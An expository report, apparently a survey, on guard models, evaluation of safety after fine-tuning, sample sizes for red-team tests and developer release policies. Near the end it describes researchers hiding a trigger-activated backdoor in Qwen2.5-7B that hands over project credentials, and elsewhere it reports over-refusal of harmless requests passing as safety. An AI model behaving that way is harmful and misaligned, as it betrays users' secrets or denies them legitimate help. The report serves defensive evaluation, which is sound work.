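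Na also tested the effect of wrong training labels, which are common because both people and language models make labelling mistakes. Flipping 30% of LeanGuard's training labels at random lowered its F1 from 83.0 to 80.6. A smaller model of a different design, also trained only on labels, fell from 80.0 to 75.4. Na takes this as evidence against the belief that heavier reasoning guards are more robust, but the experiment did not include a reasoning guard. Random errors are also easier to tolerate than consistent ones. If reviewers always mark medical questions as unsafe, a guard trained on their labels will learn to do the same.

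These results are still encouraging for a company that wants to train a small guard on its own imperfect moderation records. LeanGuard reached an F1 of 81.4 with a quarter of the training data, about 32,000 examples.

### Stricter and looser policies

All of these scores depend on where someone drew the line between safe and unsafe. Ding and colleagues, from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and ByteDance, built the benchmark FlexBench to test guards when that line moves. Their own guard, FlexGuard, had the best average score on it.

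FlexBench has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-and-reply pairs from existing English datasets. Annotators placed each item in one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. Under the strict policy, only benign items count as safe. The moderate policy also allows low-severity items, and the loose policy allows moderate ones too. Half the items are benign and the other four tiers are equal in size, so a program that flagged everything would get the F1 scores in the second row below. The other scores are for guard models classifying prompts, with a threshold tuned for each policy.

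| | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items that are unsafe | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts falls by 19.2% (16 points) from the strict policy to the loose one. Ding and colleagues treat this as a sign that guards are brittle when policies change, but the falling base rate of unsafe prompts could explain much of it. The F1 of a guard with 80% recall and a 13% false positive rate under both policies would drop from 83 to 73. With 90% recall and a 27% false positive rate, it would drop from 83 to 66. The results for replies are better evidence of brittleness, because Qwen3Guard's F1 rose from 69.2 under the strict policy to 79.5 under the loose one, even though the change in base rate would tend to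 lower it. A developer who chose Qwen3Guard for its strict-policy score on prompts could find that it performs worse on replies under the same policy.

Under the strict and moderate policies, Llama Guard 3 did no better than a baseline that flags everything. Its strict score on replies was also 66.7. The likely reason is that its scores barely separate mild violations from harmless text, so the threshold with the best F1 flagged nearly everything. It beat the baseline under the loose policy, which counts only serious violations. These results fit Meta's training of the model on crimes, weapons and similar hazards, and they make it a poor choice for a children's product meant to block mild content.

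FlexGuard had an advantage because its developers trained it on severity scores that follow the same five tiers as the benchmark. Its lead mostly disappeared on other groups' tests. On five public prompt benchmarks with their original labels, it averaged 84.0, level with Qwen3Guard's looser setting and just behind BingoGuard at 84.4.

The severity labels are also open to dispute. A language model proposed a label for each item, and people then checked it. The model and the people agreed on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of replies, even with a written rubric. With this much disagreement, a gap of one or two points between guards may not show that one is better.

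### Images, audio and video

Meta's single-image recall of 41% suggests that guards are weaker outside text. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose models and eight dedicated guards, all of which accept several kinds of input, but did not test Llama Guard. The researchers, from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, fine-tuned three of the guards themselves on a separate part of the benchmark's data. The benchmark combines about 184,000 items from 37 sources. The researchers converted existing labels to a common policy or assigned new ones with the help of language models.

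For ordinary unsafe requests, results varied even within the same kind of input. Average F1 on text was 0.91 on one dataset and 0.65 on ToxicChat. On VLGuard, an image dataset, it was 0.72. Average recall on two sets of harmful audio was 0.91 and 0.81. Models did worst on SIUO, in which the text and the image are each harmless alone but unsafe together. Average recall there was 0.39, and OmniGuard-7B, a dedicated guard, caught only 8%. Models also did poorly on video, catching an average of 42% of harmful clips when the clips came without any text.

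On harmless questions from general-purpose benchmarks, the tested models wrongly flagged an average of 10% of text questions, 17% of image questions, 12% of spoken questions and 15% of video questions. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B wrongly flagged 37% of the spoken questions and 47% of the video questions, but a developer who looked only at the harmful test items would have picked it as the best guard because it scored highest on ordinary unsafe requests.

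To check whether the models were reacting to harmful content, Wang and colleagues replaced text with filler words, images with blank ones, audio with silence and video with blank clips, then asked for a verdict again. MultiGuard, another dedicated guard, still labelled 77% of these empty inputs unsafe on average, so some of its apparent success on harmful material must come from flagging inputs regardless of their content. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small general-purpose model, did even worse, flagging nearly all the blanked text, images and audio.

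The team built its own guard by fine-tuning Qwen3-Omni-30B. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on ordinary unsafe requests from 79.3 to 85.4, but it also raised the false positive rate on blanked images from 19% to 49%. A general-purpose model, MiMo-V2.5, came first in the team's overall ranking, which also counts harmless inputs.

### From chat to agents

A guard receives an agent's work as a log of tool calls, results and messages, which looks very different from a chat. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), from Monash University and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, tested whether guards trained on chat still work on such logs and on policies absent from their training. The paper proposes a guard, UniGuard-0.6B, but tests it on benchmarks from other groups. ATBench contains agent logs, while PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench require the guard to apply a policy supplied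 with each case. The scores are F1.

| | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| AgentDoG | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| UniGuard | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

An F1 of 7.3 most likely means that Llama Guard 3 missed nearly all the unsafe agent logs. The small Qwen3Guard scored 85.2 on the prompts of WildGuardTest, a public chat benchmark, but 9.8 on ATBench, so developers can learn little from a good chat score about how a guard will perform on agents. A larger Qwen3Guard, with four billion parameters, scored slightly lower on ATBench, at 8.3.

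AgentDoG, PolicyGuard and DynaGuard each outscored every other open guard on one benchmark, and each of those benchmarks shares authors with the guard that led it. The overlap isn't necessarily improper, since a team that cares about agent logs will naturally build both a test and a guard for them, but a guard's score on its developers' own benchmark is probably close to the best it will ever do. PolicyGuard fell from 87.6 on its own benchmark to 7.1 on agent logs. The same caution applies to the SingGuard-NSFA guards for agents, whose developers measured F1 scores above 94% on their own benchmarks, according to Help Net Security.

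Pham and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a guard's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a guard is right 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the gap is 30 points. Expected calibration error averages this gap over all cases, and for Llama Guard 3 it was 32 to 41 points on the three benchmarks. Many products block confident detections automatically and send uncertain ones to a person. With errors this large, many of the guard's mistakes would be treated as confident decisions and get no human review.

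UniGuard was fairly steady across all three benchmarks, with calibration errors of 6 to 10 points. Its developers started from the small Qwen3Guard and took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets. They had a language model rewrite each case as a conversation, an agent log and a log of several agents working together, then trained the guard to treat the versions alike. UniGuard's F1 on ordinary chat benchmarks fell by only 0.35 points on average. However, the training logs were synthetic, and the developers do not claim that the guard would work on new tools or new kinds of harm.

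### Predicting how a guard will do in a product

Benchmarks are most useful for ruling a guard out. Llama Guard 3 scored too poorly on agent logs to be relied on to supervise an agent's tool calls in any product. A large gap between two guards on the same test is also informative if neither developer built the test.

A developer can combine recall and the false positive rate with the product's own base rate, as in the example of 10,000 replies, but both rates also vary with the text being classified. In tests by Ding and colleagues on public benchmarks, Llama Guard 3's F1 ranged from 48.6 on ToxicChat prompts to 89.8 on replies in XSTest, a set built to provoke false alarms. Switching Qwen3Guard from its strict to its loose setting raised its score on ToxicChat from 63.8 to 81.3 without any change to the weights. A developer could not have predicted from any single score in this range how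 a guard model would perform on a new product.

Some products also differ from every common benchmark. Na found that a guard reading only the first 512 tokens of each item could match a reasoning guard, because most public test items are short or have the decisive content near the start. A company whose assistant writes 20-page reports can learn little from such a test about whether a guard would catch harmful advice on page 15. The four best models that Wang and colleagues examined averaged 90% accuracy on plainly unsafe content such as fraud, but 73% on unlicensed professional advice, which matters far more to a medical or legal chatbot. Deliberate evasion lowers all these figures further.

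A developer can easily estimate the guard's false positive rate by running it for a day without letting it block anything, provided unsafe replies are rare. Nearly every flag is a false alarm in that case, so the share of replies flagged is close to the false positive rate. In the example with a base rate of 1%, the guard flags 11.6% of all replies, and its true false positive rate is 11%. Recall is much harder to measure, because the 31 missed replies are scattered among the 8,842 that the guard let through. Someone who read 100 of those 8,842 at random would have about a 70% chance of finding no unsafe reply, and might conclude that the guard was catching everything.

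## Experiments on fine-tuned models and the tests needed to catch changes

Upstream developers test the weights they release, but fine-tuning changes those weights. A model that refused dangerous requests at release may answer them after a company trains it on customer emails or product manuals, even if the material is harmless. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023 for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Researchers have found the same effect in newer models, but its size varies so much that a developer can't predict it for a particular model.

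### Refusals before and after fine-tuning

For *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open-weight models for four routine jobs: sorting news stories by topic, judging whether film reviews are positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. Each run used 9,000 examples. The team tested the models before and after fine-tuning with harmful requests from three public benchmarks, and a classifier judged the answers. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over the benchmarks. The figures for the fine-tuned models are also averaged over the four jobs.

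| Model | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | +11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | +10.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | +3.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | +0.5 |
| Mean | 32.2% | 39.9% | +7.7 |

The effect of fine-tuning depended on the training task as well as the model. Training on film reviews raised Qwen3-1.7B's rate from 28.6% to 53.3%, an increase that a developer would have no reason to expect from that kind of data. Training on yes-or-no questions lowered Llama-3-8B's rate slightly, to 34.1%.

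The rates of harmful answers in the table depend heavily on the judge. The team had a second model, Qwen3.5-Flash, judge a sample of Qwen2.5-7B's answers. It classed 56 of 2,400 answers as harmful before fine-tuning (2.3%) and 80 of 2,400 after (3.3%), less than a tenth of the first judge's rates. The relative increase was between a third and a half with both judges, so the direction of the change is better established than the number of harmful answers a user would see.

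### How much results vary between runs

Fraser and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, studied whether such measurements are repeatable. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of ordinary instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, each cut to 14,624 examples with no safety-related questions. They trained every combination five times, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each of five passes through the data, which gave 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, including those from a control experiment. They tested the checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories.

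Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests answered in every combination, by an amount that depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, copies of Llama trained on Dolly for four passes scored from 0.73 to 0.82, a gap of about 40 prompts. If a company tests one copy and then retrains on the same data, the new model's score may differ from the old one by several points.

Results also varied when the team tested the same copy five times, because language models normally pick words with some randomness. One fine-tuned Llama scolded the user for requesting an attack on Asian students in one run and wrote the attack in another. Scores generally varied more between runs for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

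The control experiment helps to explain the loss of safety. The team had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This reduced safety much less than training on the original answers, so the new content or style seems to matter more than updating the weights. Although the paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, its links lead to the versions without instruction tuning. If the team used those, the models had less safety training to lose than the ones most companies would start from.

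OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service gave the opposite result. Customers upload data, and OpenAI trains the model on its own servers. After training on Dolly or Alpaca, GPT-4o-mini answered fewer harmful requests. According to the log of one job, OpenAI evaluated the new model against its usage policies for about 13 minutes before enabling it. Fraser and colleagues think OpenAI also adds safeguards during training or use, though outsiders can't confirm this. Even so, the version trained on Dolly wrote a death threat, which the team never saw from the original model. A company that fine-tunes open weights on its own hardware has to run any such checks itself.

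### An audit of public fine-tunes

Models fine-tuned in laboratory experiments may not resemble the ones people download. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, audits public fine-tunes and proposes a patch for restoring lost safety. The researchers started with small models on Hugging Face that had many derivatives. Four of these together had about 2,700 tagged derivatives, which a keyword filter cut to about 1,300. A language model then scored each model card on whether it documented the task, method, data and safety, and the researchers picked a varied group from the top scorers. They deliberately included models trained on harmful data and models modified to remove refusals.

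The main study compares 12 models with two reference models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. It uses 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, about 40% of which count towards the scores. The benchmarks fall into four groups, or axes: five on harmful requests, five on help with cyberattacks, three on refusing harmless requests, and two on general knowledge and reasoning. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

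One of the eight models in the Llama group is Llama-3.2-1B before Meta's instruction tuning. The last column leaves it out because it never had the safety training that the audit measures.

| Axis | Reference model's score | Mean loss, all eight | Mean loss, seven fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Cyber | 61.0 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Accepting harmless requests | 27.4 | −2.6 (a gain) | −2.4 (a gain) |
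| General ability | 16.9 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

Most of the remaining decline comes from one model, Aegis-SFT-DPO, which lost 14.2 points on safety and 29.9 on cyber. The other six lost an average of 1.3 points on safety and gained 4.3 on cyber. The audit is therefore evidence that some public fine-tunes are much less safe than their parent models, but not that a typical one is.

Some fine-tuned models became safer. Vikhr-Instruct gained 6.2 points on safety and 11.6 on cyber, and CyberXP_Agent gained 16.2 on cyber while losing 2.0 on safety. Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained 18.5 on safety but lost 29.7 on accepting harmless requests, so its apparent safety may come largely from refusing more requests of all kinds. A developer who ran only the safety benchmarks would have seen an improvement and missed the loss.

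The sample is small and not random, as Han and Takahashi acknowledge, so the means describe these models, not Hugging Face as a whole. Four derivatives of the larger Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.4 points higher than their parent on safety, but 8.4 lower on cyber and 13.4 lower on general ability. The scoring may also have been imprecise. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote, but all three agreed on only 22.4% of items. A Llama with its refusals deliberately removed lost only 1.9 points on safety, which suggests the test may not measure refusals well. The researchers also gave every model the same instructions to refuse unsafe requests, so a product with different instructions could get different results.

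Model cards were a poor guide to which fine-tunes had changed. Someone choosing a fine-tune from Hugging Face would have to test it, with less information than its maker had. *SafeTune (2026)* presents tools for measuring and repairing lost safety, and describes the developer who did the fine-tuning as best placed to do both. Its advice on repairs comes from models that its own team fine-tuned, and it remains an open question whether that advice works on someone else's model without training logs.

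### Changes that a standard test can miss

A refusal test can miss a defect because of the settings used to run it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. Training on harmful advice made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests and to seek resources or access that a task didn't need. Training on correct advice had far less effect. Only some traits changed, and an overall average would have hidden the change.

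Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful advice behaved just like one trained only on correct advice, and a difference appeared only at 90%. When Kaplan turned reasoning off, the same models gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a model could pass its test in one setting and then run in another. Kaplan used deliberately harmful data and only two small models, and an ordinary company's data may never produce a change like this. But running the test twice, with reasoning on and off, is an easy precaution.

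### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a developer puts n independent harmful requests to a fine-tuned model, and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 prompts without a failure, the upper bound is about 1%, so the developer can't exclude a failure rate just below 1%. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a 1% failure rate takes at least 299 prompts.

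This rate is per harmful request. If a chatbot receives a million prompts a month and 1% of them are harmful, a 1% failure rate means 100 harmful answers a month. A company might accept that for insults but not for instructions on making a poison.

Rare failures take far more testing to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure, a developer needs about 3,000 trials. With 300, the chance is 26%. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs (2025)* gives one in a million as an example of how rarely a well-trained model might produce an unsafe output. At that rate, a 95% chance of seeing one would take about three million trials.

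Kaur argues that skilled attackers are a better way to look for rare failures than ever larger sets of fixed prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an attack method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attempt is as reassuring as about 4,400 prompts without a failure, when testing for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. In practice, a developer would need to know how often the method works on models already known to be safe. If it succeeds against safe and unsafe models equally often, a failed attack doesn't help the developer tell which kind they have.

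Developers who fine-tune usually want to know whether the model got worse. For two separate sets of prompts, one for each model, the number needed per model is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives about 430 prompts per model, and a slightly more exact version gives 435. SORRY-Bench, with 440, is just big enough. A developer who used 100 prompts would miss this doubling of the failure rate nearly three times in four. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 8,200 prompts per model.

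Testing the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and comparing their answers to each one usually reduces the number of prompts needed. Suppose 7% of prompts go from a refusal to a harmful answer after fine-tuning and 2% go the other way. The failure rate rises by five points, and about 280 prompts are enough to detect the increase. Kaplan uses this paired design and adds a null test, which compares two runs of the same unchanged model. Any difference between those runs is noise, so a change of similar size after fine-tuning is weak evidence that fine-tuning had an effect.

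These figures all assume independent trials. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each of 30 questions on self-interest, but treats the questions rather than the 180 paraphrases as the independent units. If answers to paraphrases of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, 300 prompts made from 50 questions are equivalent to only about 86 independent prompts (300 / (1 + 5 × 0.5)). The upper bound after a clean test is then about 3.5% instead of 1%.

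Repeating a prompt shows whether a model answers it consistently, although ten answers to each of 30 prompts still test only 30 requests. *The Instability of Safety (2025)* reports that testers who take one answer per prompt misclassify 7.6% of prompts as safe or unsafe. It recommends at least three answers per prompt for a benchmark and ten or more before deployment. Answers also flipped more often at higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The flip rate was 7.8% at a temperature of zero and 19.4% at a temperature of 1, so a developer should test at the temperature the product will use.

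### Unrepresentative prompts and inaccurate judges

A larger test won't catch a defect if it leaves out the requests that trigger the defect. Suppose 90% of the harmful requests that a product receives are in plain language, and the model refuses them all. The other 10% are in slang, and the model answers one in ten of those, so its true failure rate is 1%. A developer who tests only plain requests will see no failures after 300 prompts or after 30,000. The larger test will give an upper bound on the failure rate that is closer to zero, but the bound applies only to plain requests, and users will still get harmful answers to requests in slang.

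Public benchmarks aren't designed around a particular product's users. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in each of its 44 categories, including categories those users may never raise. A medical chatbot's developer might learn more from 300 requests adapted from its own logs than from all 440 benchmark prompts. Ten prompts are also too few to estimate the failure rate in one category precisely. If a model fails none of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still about 26%.

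An inaccurate automatic judge distorts the count itself. If its recall is s and its false positive rate is f, then

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If a judge never raises a false alarm but misses one harmful answer in five, 300 prompts with nothing marked harmful give an upper bound of 1.25% on the rate of harmful answers. The developer would need 375 prompts to bring the bound back to 1%. If the judge also marks 5% of acceptable answers as harmful, even a perfect model will appear to fail about 15 times in 300, and someone would have to read those answers before drawing any conclusion.

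With both kinds of error, a real rise from 5% to 10% is measured as a rise from 8.75% to 12.5%, and detecting it takes about 1,060 prompts per model instead of 435. Kaplan points out that a judge's constant biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison. This is true of the overall level, but the measured change still shrinks, here from 5 points to 3.75. The biases may also not be constant, because fine-tuning often changes a model's style and a judge may read short or oddly phrased refusals differently. Han and Takahashi found that their judges had marked some answers as harmful even though the answers opened with an apology and a refusal.

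Judges also differ in what they count as fulfilling a request. The SORRY-Bench judge marked a request for insults as fulfilled when the fine-tuned Llama had produced only a harmless remark about the economy. A developer who cares about harm would also want to measure how harmful the answers are, or have a person read a sample of them.

Money for a better judge is sometimes better spent on more questions. In Kaplan's experiments, adding questions improved precision more than improving the judge would have, because most of the noise came from the model's own variability. This result may not hold for a judge as uncertain as the ones in the audit.

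### What a guard model still covers

Fine-tuning the main model leaves the guard model's weights unchanged. An input filter works exactly as well as before, since the user's prompts don't depend on the main model. An output filter still runs, but it now classifies the fine-tuned model's text, so its recall may change.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the share of harmful requests that the model answers from 5% to 10%, and an output filter catches 69% of the harmful answers, as Llama Guard 4 did in Meta's English test. The share that reaches users doubles from 1.55% to 3.1%. That is still below the original model's 5% without a filter, so the guard is worth having. But the product is less safe than the developer measured before fine-tuning, and the guard doesn't directly show this. A rise in flagged answers could indicate the change if the developer counts them. A downstream developer who publishes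 a fine-tuned model can't rely on a guard to protect the next user, who can switch it off.

The Llama group's largest average loss was in general ability, which no safety filter can restore. Fine-tuning made models throughout the Qwen group refuse more harmless requests, and a filter can only add to those refusals. Subtly harmful medical advice is a harder case, because developers who fine-tune on medical data are also the most likely to have removed Llama Guard 4's category for specialised advice.

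Developers sometimes fine-tune the guard as well, which can damage it. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained three guard models on 2,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions. IBM's Granite Guardian went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none, and its output became incoherent. In Llama Guard 3, the internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts shrank but did not disappear. This is weak evidence about normal practice, because the behaviour test had only 20 harmful prompts and scored the answers by keyword. Alpaca also teaches a model to follow instructions, while a sensible developer would train a guard on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text. A few test prompts would reveal a collapse like Granite Guardian's, but detecting a five-point drop in a guard's recall would take at least hundreds of unsafe examples.

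## How model developers and deployers use guard models

Some developers of open-weight models also publish a guard model. Some test their weights with a filter running, while others test without one. Deployers need to know which setup was used before they rely on a safety result, because a result measured with a filter reflects both the model and the filter.

### What Meta tested in Muse Glimmer

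According to the Muse Glimmer model card, Meta ran safety tests for common uses on the model together with its filters, and used dedicated benchmarks to look for weaknesses in the model itself. Meta also asks developers to run their own tests and recommends that a person confirm irreversible actions when the model works as an agent.

A model's failure rate can be much higher without filters than with them. Suppose a filtered system gives harmful answers to 2% of adversarial prompts (Meta's model card has no such figure). If the filters catch 69% of harmful answers, the model produces them for about 6.5% of prompts (0.02 / 0.31). If they catch 90%, the model's own rate is 20%. A company that downloads the weights and skips the filters would get the higher rate, but it can't calculate that rate without knowing the filters' recall. It would also see fewer refusals of harmless requests, since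 some of those come from the filters.

The card's main results table has scores for two safety benchmarks, one on privacy and one on prompt injection. Prompt injection attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time against Muse Glimmer, 25.6% against Google's Gemma4-31B and 40.3% against Qwen3.6-27B. Neither benchmark measures how often the model answers a plainly harmful request, which a deployer would need to know to estimate the harm left after filtering.

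Meta's list of released files has no guard model, so deployers must choose one themselves and test it with Muse Glimmer.

### gpt-oss, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Inkling

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 and warned in the model card that developers might need extra safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. It tested both the released model and a version it had fine-tuned for misuse in biology and cybersecurity. It released separate guard models, gpt-oss-safeguard, almost three months later.

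Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and, on the same day, a separate guard model for images called ShieldGemma 2. In the Gemma 3 model card, Google says that all the safety testing was done without filters and advises developers to add safeguards suited to their product. Qwen also publishes its guard model separately, and released Qwen3Guard about five months after the main Qwen3 models.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists three kinds of test: internal evaluations, testing by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study designed to bring out the models' worst capabilities. One internal evaluation paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. This can show when a model looks safe only because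 it refuses anything suspicious. The outside testers had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.

| Release | Guard model from the same developer | What the developer tested |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | Llama Guard 4, published separately | Common uses with filters; specific capabilities on dedicated benchmarks |
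| gpt-oss | gpt-oss-safeguard, published later | The released model and a version fine-tuned for misuse |
| Gemma 3 | ShieldGemma 2, for images | The model without filters |
| Inkling | None named in the list of tests | The model, with outside testers and a fine-tuning study |

Unfiltered results are more useful to a deployer who plans to choose a guard, because they give the main model's own failure rate. Filtered results are closer to what users would experience, but only in a product with the same filters and settings. Developers could publish both with little extra work by saving the model's answers from an unfiltered test, then running the guard over the saved prompts and answers.

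The fine-tuning studies cover a third situation, in which someone deliberately removes the model's safety training. They provide little evidence about accidental damage from fine-tuning on film reviews or customer emails. Meta publishes Muse Glimmer's full-precision weights for fine-tuning but mentions no fine-tuned version in the model card.

These developers at least describe some of their tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety results for only 3.6%, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article in the Bulgarian outlet Actualno. The companies may have tested some of the other models privately, but unpublished results don't help a deployer choose between them.

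### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its systemic risk policy. The policy treats releasing a model's weights and offering the model on DeepSeek's website or API as separate decisions. According to Liu (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the safeguards on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights. DeepSeek therefore requires every model it plans to release openly to be tested without those safeguards.

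The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek places the model in one of three tiers in each area:

| Tier | Capability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, mitigations and committee approval |
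| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and documented evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

DeepSeek classifies each area separately, so an excellent overall benchmark score doesn't put a model in L3, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that if DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some capabilities. It could still offer the model through its own service.

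The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and from teams such as safety, legal and product. It can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek keeps the evidence for an L3 release in internal records, so a deployer may learn that the model passed without seeing the results. The policy also sets conditions for future releases, but it is unclear how strictly DeepSeek will apply them when a competitor is about to publish a stronger model.

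The tiers depend on what other companies have released. A model could be L2 in December and L1 in March without changing, because someone else had published a more capable one. Thinking Machines Lab used a similar comparison when it concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Meta likewise found Muse Glimmer less capable in chemistry and biology than larger open models. Such comparisons are a sensible way to decide whether one more release would help an attacker who already has alternatives. But a hospital can't use them to decide whether a model is safe enough to answer its patients, because the risk to patients doesn't depend on how risky other models are.

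Developers can also reduce a model's dangerous capabilities in its weights. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with weaker offensive cyber abilities, according to Actualno. Thinking Machines Lab is researching whether training can remove dangerous specialised knowledge. Nobody can switch off a change to the weights as they can a filter, though fine-tuning might restore some of what was removed.

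### Controls that pass to the enterprise

In October, Scovetta (2026) announced guidance for deployers from Microsoft and NVIDIA in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Help Net Security reports that the guidance sorts the risks into five categories and 30 more specific types, on subjects such as cybersecurity, data protection and bias.

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to verify a model's cryptographic signature before testing its behavior. A valid signature shows that the file matches the one its publisher signed. If there is no signature, they recommend recording the model's integrity as an open risk.

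Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model ran inside a coding tool and encountered a secret trigger, it handed over the project's credentials. Testing behaviour is not enough to catch such a backdoor, because a developer could run thousands of ordinary safety prompts without including the trigger. Checking Qwen's signature would expose a copy altered after release, but a company that chooses someone else's fine-tune would need to trust that person's signature instead.

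The other controls apply after deployment. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend watching for new variants, newly reported vulnerabilities and changes to the repository that distributes the model. They also recommend controls that companies can update quickly, such as input filtering, output moderation, rate limits and human oversight, because retraining and redistributing weights may take too long. The need for quick updates is a good argument for a separate guard model. A company can add a category to Llama Guard's prompt the same day it discovers a new kind of misuse, although it would still have to test the change.

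### EU duties for companies that modify a model

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model can itself become a provider of such a model. It then has to produce technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties cover only the modification. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that these duties apply when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

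Hardly any ordinary fine-tuning comes close to the threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and the computation needed to train a given model grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so a company would have to train it on some five trillion more to reach it. In the SafeGene experiments, the runs that made models answer more harmful requests used 9,000 examples each. The Act may impose other duties based on what a product does, such as screening job applicants, but the rules for modifiers leave most companies free to decide whether to retest a fine-tuned model.

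### Adding a guard through a wrapper

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library gives different guard models a common interface, so developers can switch between them without rewriting their product. The library also has some decisions built in that developers might not notice.

The wrapper for Llama Guard supports version 3 but excludes version 4 because it needs image-processing software that the library doesn't include. A developer who adds Llama Guard this way gets a guard from July 2024. Mozilla.ai lists one set of benchmark results for version 3 without saying whether they came from the one-billion or the eight-billion-parameter model. On two sets of harmless prompts that look suspicious, the false positive rate was 2.8% (XSTest) and 12.6% (OR-Bench).

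The wrapper also lets a message through whenever the guard's output doesn't contain the word "unsafe". This works when the guard answers in the expected format. If the guard produces gibberish, as Granite Guardian did after fine-tuning on Alpaca, every message goes through. A cautious developer would let a message through only if the output begins with "safe" and hold all others. They would also include a few obviously harmful messages in an automatic daily test.

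### OneShield on InstructLab

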